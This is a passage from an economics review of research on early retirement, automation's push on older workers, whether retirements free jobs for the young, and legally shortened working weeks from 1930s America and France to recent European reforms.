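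In the United States, the implicit tax on continued work was small at the ages when many Europeans were leaving work. Coile and Gruber calculated that the median male worker faced a small tax from Social Security at ages 55 to 61, almost none at 62 to 64 and a large one from 65 to 69. American men still retired in large numbers at 62. Costa suggests that some had saved too little to stop earlier and left as soon as they could claim a benefit, an effect the implicit tax does not measure.

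### Whether technology pushes older workers out

A generous pension would draw people out of work even without new technology. In theory, new technology could either hasten or delay retirement. Older workers have fewer years left to benefit from retraining, so they may leave when their skills go out of date. But new technology can also raise their productivity and pay, which gives them a reason to stay. To separate the effect of technology from other influences, economists look for cases in which it reached similar workers at different times.

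Office computers are one such case. In *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, Hudomiet and Willis (2021) studied Americans aged 50 to 69 from 1984 to 2017, using a large government survey that interviews the same people a year apart. For each occupation and year, they estimated a "knowledge gap", roughly how far older workers lagged behind people in their forties in using computers at work. *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of secretaries in 1992. If 70% of those in their forties used word processors and 60% of those over 50 did, the gap was 10 percentage points.

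Hudomiet and Willis then tested whether more older workers left the labor force in years when their occupation's gap was unusually wide. A second test added younger colleagues in the same occupation and year as a control group. A gap of 10 points raised the share of older workers who left the labor force each year from about 8% to between 9% and 9.4%. Older workers' wages also fell by between 2.5% and 7%. The effects were largest for women, office workers and people aged 60 to 64.

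The more reliable version of the test found no increase in moves from work to unemployment. Computers therefore pushed people out in a way that the official unemployment rate would not have captured. Some may have been happy to leave, but others fit the definition of hidden unemployment, and the study can't show how many. In a separate survey, people with a knowledge gap expected to retire earlier than others, and they went on to work fewer years before 65.

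The push was temporary. The gap peaked in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had largely closed by the mid-2010s, as older people learned to use computers and those who had never used them retired. The push affected people who had chosen their occupations before anyone knew that computers were coming.

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) studied 35,567 Dutch companies between 2000 and 2016, using what they spent on outside automation services such as warehouse systems and self-service checkouts. Most firms spend little in a normal year, so the researchers looked for years in which automation's share of a firm's costs was at least three times its usual level. About 29% of firms had at least one such spike. The researchers compared people who had worked at these firms for three years or more with similar people at firms that automated at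 least five years later.

Over five years, the average worker at an automating firm lost about 10% of a year's pay, or roughly €4,000, mostly because of days without work. Bessen and colleagues' published version (2023) puts the loss at 9%. Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits offset only about 15% of the loss. By the fifth year, 2.0% of these workers had retired early, compared with 1.7% of the control group.

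That is an 18% rise, but only three extra retirees per thousand workers. This is an average over everyone at the firm, including people in their thirties who could not have retired, so the effect on workers near retirement age must have been larger. The timing may also have kept the number down, because the automation spikes in the main comparison happened between 2003 and 2011, and a Dutch reform reduced early retirement in 2006. Twenty years earlier, more of these workers would probably have retired through the VUT.

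Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when Dutch firms spent heavily on computers. Their results may differ from Hudomiet and Willis's because their data start in 2000, when the American knowledge gap was already closing. By then, new office computers probably changed little for a 58-year-old who had been using one for ten years. The Dutch data also measure firms' hardware purchases, while the American study measures whether older people were behind in using computers.

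### When an easy exit meets automation

Yashiro and colleagues measured the combined effect of automation and the tunnel, a well-known way out of work, on workers aged 50 and over in Finland. They followed these workers through linked employer and employee records and scored each occupation for its risk of automation. "High" risk means one standard deviation above the average. The table gives the increase in a worker's yearly chance of leaving employment, compared with someone at average risk who could not yet use the tunnel.

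| | Average automation risk | High automation risk |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tunnel | (baseline) | +1.1 points |
| Access to the tunnel | +1.8 points | +4.0 points |

A worker with both is 4.0 percentage points more likely to leave employment, 1.1 points more than the 2.9 expected from adding the two effects. For people aged 57 and 58, this is an increase of 80% in the chance of leaving. The results were similar when the researchers scored occupations by how routine their tasks were or by how much they used computer skills.

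Either workers or employers could produce this result. A worker whose skills are losing value has more reason to take the tunnel than to retrain. An employer who wants to shrink an outdated department can cause less hardship and anger by dismissing the people who will have an income until retirement. *Shortening the period of extended unemployment benefits increases employment among older workers*, a note from the Finnish economic research institute VATT, warns that the system encourages firms to choose those workers for dismissal. The estimates count everyone who left employment, whether the worker or the employer made the decision.

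Yashiro and colleagues also simulated restricting access to the tunnel. People in occupations with a high automation risk would work substantially longer, while people in low-risk occupations would hardly change their behavior. The workers most threatened by automation therefore benefited most from the tunnel and would lose the most from a reform. They favor closing the tunnel, partly because older workers have little reason to train while it is open. They also want tailored training and job-search help for low- and middle-skilled men in routine jobs, who would lose this route to early retirement before they had other work.

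## Whether early retirement opened jobs for the young

Pierre Mauroy had asked older French workers to make way for the young, and many stopped working. Between 1971 and 1993, the share of French people aged 55 to 64 with a job fell by about 21 percentage points. But the share of people aged 20 to 24 with a job fell by about as much, and youth unemployment rose.

### Twelve countries compared

The French figures come from Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2009), in *Social Security Programs and Retirement Around the World*, the summary of a project in which research teams in 12 rich countries followed the same template. Each team collected yearly figures on employment among people aged 55 to 64 and on employment and unemployment among people aged 20 to 24. The longest series, Germany's, runs from 1960 to 2006. Recessions hurt both age groups at once, so the researchers also made a version of the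 data that removed the changes they could predict from income per head, economic growth and the size of manufacturing.

If retirements free up jobs, youth employment should rise when older people's employment falls. The researchers looked at large pension reforms, some of which made early retirement easier and others harder. The table shows the changes in percentage points, before adjusting for the state of the economy.

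| Reform | Years | Employment, ages 55–64 | Employment, ages 20–24 | Unemployment, ages 20–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany allows early pensions | 1972–76 | −7 | −2 | +1.7 |
| Denmark opens an early-retirement scheme | 1978–83 | −23 (men aged 61–65) | about −4 | about +4 |
| France opens several schemes and lowers the pension age | 1971–93 | about −21 | about −21 | up |
| France tightens its pension rules | 1993–2005 | up | up | down |
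| Germany reduces pensions for early leavers | 1997–2006 | +9 | no change | slightly down |

In none of these cases did the two age groups' employment move in opposite directions.

The researchers also ran regressions on all 12 countries together, controlling for economic conditions and for fixed differences between countries and between years. When older people's employment rate was 1 point higher, the employment rate for people aged 20 to 24 was 0.5 to 0.9 points higher, and in most versions of the test youth unemployment was about 0.2 points lower. When the researchers instead used older people's employment rate from three years earlier, youth unemployment was 0.1 points higher, a borderline statistically significant result. That version is less likely to reflect a boom or slump that hits both groups in the same year.

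Gruber and colleagues concluded that early retirement does not give young people more jobs and may leave them with fewer. They mention lower taxes on earnings as one reason later retirement might help the young, but they did not test this explanation.

The size of the estimates suggests that another factor is involved. In the same regressions, a 1-point rise in older people's employment was associated with a fall of 0.2 to 0.9 points in the share of people aged 20 to 24 in education. Older people staying in work is unlikely to have caused that fall, but a strong job market could explain both changes.

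### Britain's Job Release Scheme

Britain tried to guarantee that each retirement would open a job. From January 1977, the Job Release Scheme paid a weekly allowance to employees who left work within a year of the state pension age (65 for men and 60 for women). The employer had to hire someone from the unemployment register, and the person leaving had to promise not to take another job or start a business.

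The scheme began in areas of high unemployment and became nationwide in April 1977. Governments then kept changing the age limit. They admitted men of 62 and 63 in 1979, tightened the rules, admitted younger men again in 1982 and tightened the rules once more after 1984. The scheme closed in early 1988.

The allowance started at £23 a week, about 40% more than the basic state pension and 70% more than unemployment benefit. It did not depend on past earnings, so it appealed mainly to low earners and to people who could also draw an employer's pension, and relatively few people took it up. Some members of Parliament wanted to link it to earnings, but the government rejected this in 1984 because of the cost. Politicians argued much less about whether the scheme worked, because they assumed unemployed people would fill most of the vacated jobs. In its 1987 election manifesto, the Labour Party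 proposed extending the scheme to men over 60 and said this could take 160,000 people out of unemployment.

Banks and colleagues measured the scheme's effect on older men by comparing those who had just become eligible through changes in the age limit with those slightly too young or too old to be affected. Over the whole period, eligibility lowered the employment rate of men aged 62 to 64 by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 44%. But when the government narrowed the scheme, employment did not clearly recover among the men who lost access. Some of them might have stopped working in the recession anyway.

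The researchers could not make a similar comparison for the young, because any unemployed young person might have filled a released job. They could only compare years, and youth unemployment was higher in years when the scheme was larger. They do not treat this as cause and effect, because the government expanded the scheme in response to rising youth unemployment and cut it back in 1985, just as youth unemployment stopped rising.

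This study found no gain for the young, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The rules required employers to hire a registered unemployed person, but not necessarily a young one. Drèze's 92% refill rate for Britain includes replacements of any age.

During the same years, the government also tried to lower the unemployment count by offering older men a higher rate of benefit if they stopped registering as unemployed. From 1981 the offer was open to men of 60 and over who had been unemployed for a year, and in 1983 the government extended it to all men of 60 and over. Officials did not expect it to release any jobs.

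### What national figures can miss

The timing problem in Britain also affects the 12-country comparison. Suppose every early retirement opened a job for a young person, but governments started schemes only when youth unemployment was climbing fast. Employment would then fall in both age groups, and the schemes would look useless in the national figures.

Gruber and colleagues knew this and looked for reforms that had nothing to do with young people's job prospects. Germany's 1972 reform fits, because youth unemployment had been very low for a decade. Denmark's 1979 scheme is a weaker example. The researchers thought youth unemployment was unlikely to have prompted it, because the rate had changed little since 1975. But their introduction quotes Denmark's labor minister calling youth unemployment "perhaps the most serious problem of today" when speaking about the scheme in 1978.

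Comparing two similar countries removes some of the effects of shocks they share. Men's employment at ages 60 to 64 fell in parallel in Britain and France until 1983, when France lowered its normal pension age to 60 while Britain kept it at 65 for men. The British rate then stayed at about 50%, while the French rate fell to 14% by 2000. Banks and colleagues found that young people in France did not gain on their British counterparts, as they should have if the extra French retirements had opened many jobs. In the later years, youth unemployment was, if anything, higher in France.

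Other broad studies reach similar conclusions. *Early retirement and employment of the young*, which covers 22 countries from 1960 to 2004, finds that older and younger workers do not replace each other and may slightly help each other. *Will Delayed Retirement by the Baby Boomers Lead to Higher Unemployment*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, deals with the timing problem by using differences in older men's death rates, which affect how many older people work but have little to do with young people's job prospects. It finds no consistent harm to younger workers in the American data, even in the Great Recession that began in 2007.

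Losses in particular places can still be masked in national figures. A firm that keeps a 62-year-old may decide not to hire a 25-year-old. The older worker's spending and taxes then support jobs at other firms, and the 25-year-old may find one of them. National data would include both effects, while a study of firms would measure only the first.

### Italy's 2011 pension reform

In December 2011, during a run on its public debt, Italy abruptly tightened its pension rules. Workers now needed up to six more years of contributions to qualify for an early pension. A woman born in 1951 who had planned to retire in November 2012 had to wait until August 2018.

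The reform is useful to researchers because employers had no warning of it, and because the government was trying to reassure lenders, not to change young people's job prospects. It blocked retirements instead of encouraging them, so if retirements open jobs for the young, the reform should have left fewer of those jobs.

*In medio stat victus* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2021) studied the reform using social security records for about 80,000 private firms with more than 15 employees. *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes* (Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter, 2021) studied 1,025 firms with at least 50 employees. *Does a Higher Retirement Age Reduce Youth Employment?* (Bertoni and Brunello, 2020) compared local labor markets with different numbers of people close to retirement.

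| Study | Young workers | Middle-aged workers |
|---|---|---|
| Boeri and colleagues | 0.2 fewer per blocked retirement | 0.7 fewer per blocked retirement |
| Carta and colleagues | 1.8% more for every 10% more older workers | 1.3% more for every 10% more older workers |
| Bertoni and Brunello | 273 fewer per 1,000 blocked retirements | 199 fewer per 1,000 blocked retirements |

Boeri and colleagues found that a firm's total staff fell by about 0.7 workers for each blocked retirement. Staff would have stayed the same if a blocked retirement had only canceled a replacement hire. The researchers attribute the fall to cost, since the typical affected firm had to pay roughly €100,000 in unplanned wages during a recession in which credit was scarce. It could not easily cut pay or dismiss older staff, so it cut middle-aged workers, many of whom did similar work.

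But the affected firms were already shrinking before the reform. Italian law made dismissals difficult, so declining firms shrank by not hiring, which left them with older workforces and more workers whose retirement the reform blocked. Boeri and colleagues try to correct for this but accept that these firms would have cut jobs anyway, so their figures probably overstate the harm.

Carta and colleagues found that output and labor costs rose in step with employment, so output per worker did not fall. They think experienced staff have skills that firms struggle to hire for, and that keeping these workers longer let firms expand. The gains for younger workers appeared only in the larger half of the firms in their sample, those with more than about 170 employees.

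They also argue that other studies measured the reform badly by dividing the number of blocked retirements by the number of older workers instead of the whole workforce. On that measure, one blocked retirement looks like a big shock to a firm with 200 employees if only two of them are over 55. This criticism applies to an earlier version of the study by Boeri and colleagues. The published version uses a count of blocked retirements, which may have a different flaw, since large firms have more blocked retirements and also lose more jobs in a recession.

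The local figures avoid some of these problems because they include people who find work at another firm. For every 1,000 blocked retirements, employment rose by 833 among older people and fell by 472 among young and middle-aged people, a net gain of about 360. If allowing earlier retirement has the opposite effect to blocking it, the refill rate would be about 57%, close to the 50% that British researchers assumed in 1985. Only about a third of the vacated jobs would go to the young.

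### Worse jobs instead of fewer jobs

A retirement can help younger workers even if the firm hires nobody new. When a 62-year-old supervisor leaves, the firm may promote a 45-year-old, then move a 30-year-old into the 45-year-old's old job. Studies that count only jobs don't capture these promotions.

*Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues, 2021) examines careers in Italian firms after the 2011 reform. When workers close to retirement had to stay one year longer on average, the wage growth of their younger coworkers fell by 2.5% a year, according to NBER's *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021). The journal version of *Career Spillovers* reports that older workers held back their colleagues only in firms with few opportunities for promotion.

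A German reform that raised women's earliest retirement age by at least three years had similar effects. Badalyan, in *Crowded Career Ladders?*, found that the affected firms promoted fewer of their younger staff and hired fewer younger people from outside. Middle-aged workers just below the older women on the career ladder lost the most.

Such losses can last for decades. *The Impact of the Retirement Slowdown on the US Youth Labor Market* (Mohnen 2025) compares American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1980 to 2017. An area whose older residents are mostly in their fifties will have fewer retirements over the next ten years than one where they are mostly in their late sixties. These age differences come largely from past birth rates, as Mohnen (2019) explains in an earlier draft, so they are unlikely to be a response to young people's job prospects.

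Young people in areas with fewer retirements were about as likely to have a job as those elsewhere, so employment rates alone would have shown no effect of retirement on the young. But fewer of them worked in high-skill jobs and more in low-skill ones, their wages were lower, and they changed jobs less often.

The overall American pattern fits this, though it is weaker evidence. *The Age Divide in the American Workplace* (Bianchi and Paradisi, 2026) describes how experienced employees who delay retirement have become more concentrated in high-paying positions. It also reports that the share of full-time private jobs held by people aged 20 to 24 fell by 7 percentage points between 1976 and 2024, the largest fall of any age group. But the baby boomers were in their early twenties in 1976, and young people now spend longer in education, so the share would probably have fallen even if nobody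 had delayed retirement.

### When a retirement opens a job

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from the length of time they cover. In the first year or two, a firm has a fixed budget and number of posts, so keeping one worker can mean not hiring another. Over decades, the economy adjusts. Women's employment is the clearest example of this adjustment in the 12-country project. In the six countries where it grew most between 1983 and 2003, it rose by 23 points on average, and men's employment fell by 2. In the other six, women's employment rose by only 6 points, yet men's fell by 4.

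Whether the firm is growing also matters, because a growing firm can keep the older worker and still hire. The losses in Italy were largest among firms that were already in trouble, and Carta and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which the harm to younger workers was concentrated in firms short of cash.

It is less clear whether a growing national economy makes the same difference. In their research review, *The effect of early retirement schemes on youth employment*, Böheim and Nice report that the estimated loss of youth jobs in Italy shrinks when the data cover a longer period. But *Does A Higher Retirement Age Reduce Youth Employment?*, from the University of Padova, reports that young people lost about as many jobs to earlier Italian reforms, which took effect while the economy was growing, as to the 2011 reform.

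When a firm is cutting staff, whether because of automation or not, an early retirement may save a colleague's job instead of opening one for a newcomer. The Italian evidence suggests that the colleague is more likely to be middle-aged than young, because middle-aged employees lost the most jobs when the government blocked retirement.

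## Shorter working weeks set by law

A government can also cut everyone's hours instead of paying some people to leave. The United States first tried this through persuasion. In November 1929, less than a month after the stock market crash, President Hoover invited leading industrialists to the White House and asked them to shorten the working week and share out the remaining work.

Some employers cut hours instead of jobs early in the Depression, as President Hoover had urged. *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013) gives the example of US Steel, which was running at 38% of capacity in December 1930 but had as many employees as a year earlier because it had cut the average week from 46.2 hours to 34.4. Across manufacturing, the week fell from 44.5 hours in June 1930 to 32.8 in June 1932. Hoover's appeals explain only part of this fall, because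 the Depression would have shortened the week anyway.

Shorter weeks saved some jobs, but far from all of them. Factories employed 7.56 million people in June 1930 and 5.10 million two years later. Total hours had halved, and at the old 44.5-hour week they would have employed only about 3.75 million. Walter Teagle, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, who led a later Hoover committee on sharing work, compared the situation to a famine, in which nobody would feed two-thirds of the people and let the rest starve. His comparison assumes a fixed amount of work, which was nearly true in 1932.

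### The thirty-hour bill

In December 1932 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama introduced a bill drafted by the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation. It would have barred from interstate trade any goods made in a workplace where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. According to Sagert, in *Thirty-Hour Week*, Black hoped the bill would create 6 million jobs, and the Senate passed it by 53 votes to 30 on April 6, 1933.

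Critics thought that sharing work only spread the misery, according to the encyclopedia entry *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*. Their concern was reasonable as far as pay went, because the bill limited hours without setting a wage. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labor secretary, stressed this gap in an oral history held by Columbia University, and called the thinking behind such plans "completely wooden and rigid." Factory workers then averaged about 39 hours a week, so a 30-hour limit would have cut their pay by more than a fifth unless hourly wages rose.

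The bill then sat in House committees for five years. Senators tried to revive it in August 1935 by substituting it for another bill, but lost 61 to 23, according to the roll-call archive Voteview. But the 1933 vote had pushed the Roosevelt administration to write an alternative, the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which each industry would negotiate a code that included shorter hours.

### The Blue Eagle campaign

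The codes took months to negotiate, so Roosevelt asked employers to sign a temporary pledge, the President's Reemployment Agreement, from August 1, 1933. Signers promised a maximum week of 35 hours, or up to 40 in some jobs, and a minimum wage. In return they could display a blue eagle, the recovery program's emblem, and 1.5 million volunteers went door to door asking households to support the firms that had one. Grossman's Labor Department history, *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, puts the number of covered employees at 16.3 million.

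The average factory week fell almost at once, to 33.8 hours by November. It had climbed to 42.9 hours during a rebound in production that summer. Factories would have needed 27% more workers to keep total hours unchanged. Neumann and colleagues found that the number of factory workers kept rising, but not by enough to make up for the shorter week, so total hours fell.

Taylor (2011) estimates in *Work-sharing During the Great Depression* that the shorter week under the 1933 President's Reemployment Agreement by itself created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months. The agreement also required firms to raise hourly wages, which offset close to half of that gain. Most of the remaining gain was lost when industry codes that let firms act as cartels replaced the agreement.

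Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2024) used records from individual factories in *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*. After the agreement, factories' weekly hours clustered at the new limits. In the steel industry, for example, the share of plants within two hours of the maximum more than doubled between July and September. They compared the number of jobs that disappeared above the limit with the number that appeared just below it, and found that employment rose by about 24% in August.

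The gain lasted through October and then faded, according to the AEA's research summary *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024). The 24% is an upper bound because it applies to factories whose weeks were near the limit, and factories that already had short weeks may have lost workers.

Workers bore part of the cost of sharing work. In industries that had started with long weeks, hourly earnings grew 9.4% faster than in other industries, but weekly earnings still fell relative to those industries.

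### Where overtime pay begins

The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935. Three years later, Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which allowed long hours but required overtime pay. From October 1938, employers had to pay one and a half times the normal wage for each hour beyond 44 a week. The threshold fell to 42 hours in 1939 and to 40 in 1940. Supporters argued that shorter hours would create jobs for millions of unskilled unemployed people, although the law initially covered industries with only about a fifth of the labor force.

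Most later reforms work the same way. As Batut and colleagues explain, the standard week is the point at which overtime rates start. Under a 40-hour law, people can still work 50 hours as long as the employer pays extra for the last ten. Some places also set a separate ceiling, such as the European Union's limit of 48 hours a week on average, including overtime.

An overtime threshold has little effect if few people work beyond it. The average American factory week was under 37 hours when the 1938 Act took effect, so Neumann and colleagues doubt that the threshold mattered much before the end of 1940.

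Employers can also cancel the overtime premium by lowering the basic wage. A worker who does 44 hours at 50 cents an hour earns $22. If overtime at time and a half starts at 40 hours, the employer owes 46 hours' pay. But if the basic wage drops to about 47.8 cents, the worker still earns $22 and neither side has a reason to change the hours.

*Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Costa, 1998) compared wholesale trade, which the Act covered, with retail trade, which it did not, between 1938 and 1950. It found that employers adjusted basic wages to offset only part of the overtime premium. Hours fell more in the South, where the new minimum wage left employers less room to cut basic pay.

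A 5% reduction in the standard week lowered the share of people working more than 40 hours by at least 18%, but employment did not rise. Costa thinks the overtime rule may have added jobs in wholesale trade, while the minimum wage probably removed some.

The American standard working week stopped getting shorter after 1940. Baker (2016), in *Shorter Workweeks Will Defeat the Robots*, attributes this to health insurance and pensions, which are largely fixed costs for each worker.

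### France's forty hours

France attempted a much larger cut in June 1936. The Popular Front, a left-wing coalition led by Léon Blum, reduced the working week from 48 hours to 40 with no loss of weekly pay, which alone raised the hourly wage by 20%. Employers had also just agreed to general raises of 7% to 15%, and workers gained two weeks of paid vacation. The government hoped that firms would have to hire more people to maintain output, and that workers with more money and free time would spend more.

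The 40-hour law took effect at different times in different industries, partly because officials first had to survey workplaces. *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression* (Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland, 2016) uses these delays to compare industries where the 40-hour week had begun with those where it had not. Output fell by about 5% when the law took effect, and perhaps by 15% in total. Prices rose by 5% to 6%.

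These estimates cover production, not jobs, though cutting the week from 48 hours to 40 is a 16.7% cut, so the 15% fall in output is roughly what would be expected if factories had hired hardly anyone and each hour had produced as much as before. The country had been in depression for years, so the assumption of a fixed amount of work should have been at its most accurate. But the assumption also requires firms to be able to maintain output at the higher hourly wage.

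Asselain (1974), in *Une erreur de politique économique*, argues that both supporters and opponents of France's 1936 40-hour law underestimated how far it would limit what French industry could produce in the short run. The government applied the law rigidly while the country was rearming. Asselain also blames the weak recovery on other causes, especially capital flight, and considers the reform a mistake that was perhaps unavoidable in the political climate of 1936. Brisset and Fèvre, in *The 40-hour workweek and the rise of economic expertise in France*, date the law's repeal to 1938.

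### From 39 hours to 35

In 1982, another left-wing French government cut the working week from 40 hours to 39, again without reducing monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz followed individual workers and found that those affected by the change became clearly more likely to leave or lose their jobs.

The best-known reform came in 1998, when France's Socialist government announced a cut in the working week from 39 hours to 35 in order to reduce unemployment. It applied to firms with at least 20 employees from 2000 and to smaller firms from 2002. Weekly pay stayed the same, which raised the hourly wage by 11.4%, and employers paid a 25% premium for hours beyond the 35th. Most managers and professionals got extra days off instead of a shorter week. Firms that signed an agreement to cut hours paid lower payroll taxes, mainly on low-paid workers.

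Early evaluations were favorable. The campaign group Attac defends an estimate of 350,000 jobs created between 1998 and 2002, which also appeared in official reports. Les Économistes atterrés' *A propos du bilan des 35h* reports that economists in the early 2000s largely agreed the laws had created jobs, but disagreed about whether this was due to the sharing of work or the lower cost of labor. In 2004, Crépon and colleagues compared firms and found a gain in jobs, which they attributed to the reductions in payroll taxes.

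Early evaluations struggled to isolate the effect of shorter hours on employment because the first firms to cut their hours were volunteers that received money for doing so and may already have been growing. Later researchers looked for groups that the law had treated differently. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared French regions and found no extra employment where the law had a stronger effect. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared workers in large and small firms and also found no gain.

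Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026) have the most detailed figures, in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*. They compared firms that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with firms that had 10 to 18, which did not have to shorten their week until 2002. By 2001 the average week had fallen by about two hours more in the larger firms. The difference was smaller than the full four-hour cut because some larger firms had not yet switched and some smaller ones had switched early.

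| Effect on the larger firms | Whole reform | Shorter week without the tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | no change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added | −1% | −1.6% |

The right-hand column shows an estimate of what would have happened if the government had shortened the week and given firms no money. Carry and colleagues calculated it from differences in how much each part of the reform affected firms. The cut in hours strongly affected firms with many full-time workers, while the tax cuts most benefited firms with many low-paid workers. As a check, they looked at firms with many full-timers and little tax relief, where employment fell by about 4%. A comparison of local labor markets, which includes new and larger firms, gave similar results.

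Under the work-sharing formula, a 4% loss of jobs implies an elasticity of labor demand above 1, about double the average published estimate. French employers may have been unusually sensitive to the higher hourly wage, and they also had less need to hire because output per hour rose.

The total number of jobs stayed the same under the reform, but managers and professionals gained jobs while lower-skilled workers lost them. Carry and colleagues calculate that about 70% of the lost output came out of the total wages of lower-skilled workers and 30% out of profits. If automation mainly displaced lower-skilled workers, a similar reform could therefore hurt the people it was supposed to help.

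Total hours fell by 6% and value added by only 1%, so each hour produced about 5% more. Part of this gain came from a more skilled workforce after the reform and more machinery per hour worked, rather than from extra effort or better organization. After allowing for both, Carry and colleagues put the true productivity gain at about 2%.

Goldberg's *Supply-Side Measures* cites the economist Robert LaJeunesse, who reads the French evidence as showing that higher output per hour offset about half of the potential of France's working-time reform to create jobs. Goldberg also reports Philippe Askenazy's estimate that, if France had carried out the reform in full, each job created would have cost the state about as much as employing a nurse or a police officer.

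### Germany, Portugal, Quebec and Chile

German unions won shorter hours through industry-by-industry bargaining rather than a national law, starting with the metalworkers in the mid-1980s. Janet Hunt compared industries that had made larger and smaller cuts. Batut and colleagues report that she found a negative effect on employment, while Raposo and van Ours report that she found no positive effect.

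Portugal's law of 1996 cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 and protected monthly pay. It formally affected more than 60% of employees, but collective agreements had already brought around half of the workforce to 40 hours or less. Raposo and van Ours found that affected workers became less likely to lose their jobs. Employment also grew more in the combinations of region and industry that the law affected most, which is one of the few positive results in this literature.

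Studies of Portuguese firms are less encouraging. An early version of one, by Asai, found that firms that had not shortened their hours before the law were growing faster than others, then cut both employment and output once they had to comply. The later, merged study, *Firm-level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024), also found that affected firms reduced employment, but that they used their labor more efficiently. An earlier paper by two of the three economists had found no effect on jobs, so the findings on employment are inconsistent even among studies of Portuguese firms.

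The two sets of Portuguese findings do not have to conflict, because the local study also counts jobs at new firms. A shorter week at higher hourly pay might also bring more people into the labor market, which the local study would capture. However, its results are more likely to be affected by other changes in those places during the same years.

Between 1997 and 2000, Quebec cut its standard work week from 44 hours to 40 without requiring employers to make up the lost pay. With no rise in the hourly wage, the work-sharing formula predicts a gain in jobs nearly as large as the cut in hours. Mikal Skuterud found no such gain, even in the industries where hours fell most.

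Wage costs therefore can't fully explain the disappointing results. In Quebec, employers may have found that some of the lost hours were not worth replacing, or that the people they could hire lacked the right skills. The cut was also small, at four hours a week per worker, or a tenth of a full-time job. A firm with three such workers cannot easily hire someone for the 12 hours lost.

Chile cut its legal working week from 48 hours to 45 in 2005. Rafael Sánchez followed affected workers and found no change in their chance of losing their jobs. Economists found the same after an earlier cut in Brazil. Both studies followed only people who already had a job, so they don't measure effects on hiring. Researchers who studied firms in Japan found that a shorter legal week reduced employment.

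Gunnesmo and Hansen, in *Labor-Market Effects of Introducing the 8-Hour Workday*, found that shorter working hours in Denmark increased employment but reduced income. In American factories in 1933, shorter hours also brought more jobs and lower pay. Shorter hours seem more likely to create jobs where workers accept lower pay, but Quebec is a counterexample.

### Five European reforms together

A single country's reform can coincide with a boom or a slump, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Batut and colleagues therefore pooled the five European cuts in the standard week between 1995 and 2007 for which data existed.

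| Country | In force | Standard week | Employees affected | Help for firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1997–98 | 44 to 40 hours | more than 60% | none |
| Italy | 1998 | 48 to 40 hours | 18% | none |
| France | 2000 | 39 to 35 hours | 80% | lower payroll contributions |
| Belgium | 2002–03 | 40 to 38 hours | 33% | one-off reduction in contributions |
| Slovenia | 2003 | 42 to 40 hours | 21% | none |

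The size of a cut in the legal working week is a poor guide to its effect. Italy cut its legal week from 48 to 40 hours, twice France's reduction of four hours, but most Italian collective agreements already set the week well below 48 hours, so the law mainly brought the legal limit into line with them.

Within each country and year, the researchers compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. This removes the effect of national booms and slumps. The sample covers 32 industries in 23 countries and ends in 2007, before the financial crisis.

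After the reforms, hours per worker fell by about 1.3% more in the exposed industries than in the others. Employment there would have risen by 1.3% if employers had replaced all the lost hours with new staff, but it fell by an estimated 2.6%. That fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a gain of about 0.7%, so employers replaced at most around half of the lost hours, and probably none. Total hours fell by about 4%.

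Because the method compares industries, it would miss a benefit that reached the whole economy. For example, workers with more free time might spend more on restaurants and travel, and those businesses might hire people. If exposed and unexposed industries gained equally, the comparison would show no effect.

### A century of shorter weeks

Pedro Gomes, an economist at Birkbeck, University of London, looked for such national effects. Gomes (2026), in *Shorter Hours, Lower Output?*, uses a historian's database of working-time laws in more than 200 economies since 1789. Data on GDP exist for 258 of the legal reductions in normal hours. Gomes measured what happened to output in two ways:

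- Local projections estimate, separately for each year after a reform, how far a country's output had moved compared with what would be expected without the reform.
- Synthetic controls build a stand-in for the reforming country from a weighted mix of other countries, chosen so that the mix follows the country's path before the reform. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

After ten years, actual working hours were about 2% lower than in the comparison case. GDP was 2.9% higher, and GDP per person was 3.4% higher.

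Economists have predicted economic harm from shorter legal hours since at least 1847, when Britain limited the working day in textile mills to ten hours. Robert Torrens warned during that debate that the industry would move abroad or that wages would have to fall by 25%. Gomes's results are strong evidence against such predictions, but weaker evidence that shorter hours make a country richer, because the gains are statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the reforms had no effect on output, chance would still produce a difference that large up to 10% of the time. Researchers more often use a 5% threshold.

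The timing of the laws is another problem, because governments may shorten the week during a boom, when employers can afford it, or during a slump, to fight unemployment. Gomes reviewed each reform, using the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to find and cross-check historical sources, and made the final classifications personally. Most of the laws followed political or external events such as national independence, the end of communism or European integration. The results were similar for laws whose timing was unrelated to economic conditions.

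But an event can be unrelated to the business cycle and still affect growth. A country that leaves communism or joins the European market may grow faster for ten years because of trade and investment, whatever happens to its working week. The comparison countries correct for this only if they went through something similar. Gomes also has a stake in the subject, having coordinated the Portuguese government's four-day-week pilot in 2023 and co-coordinated another in the Azores in 2026. Both roles were unpaid, and Gomes discloses them. The study came out only last month, so other researchers have had little time to test it.

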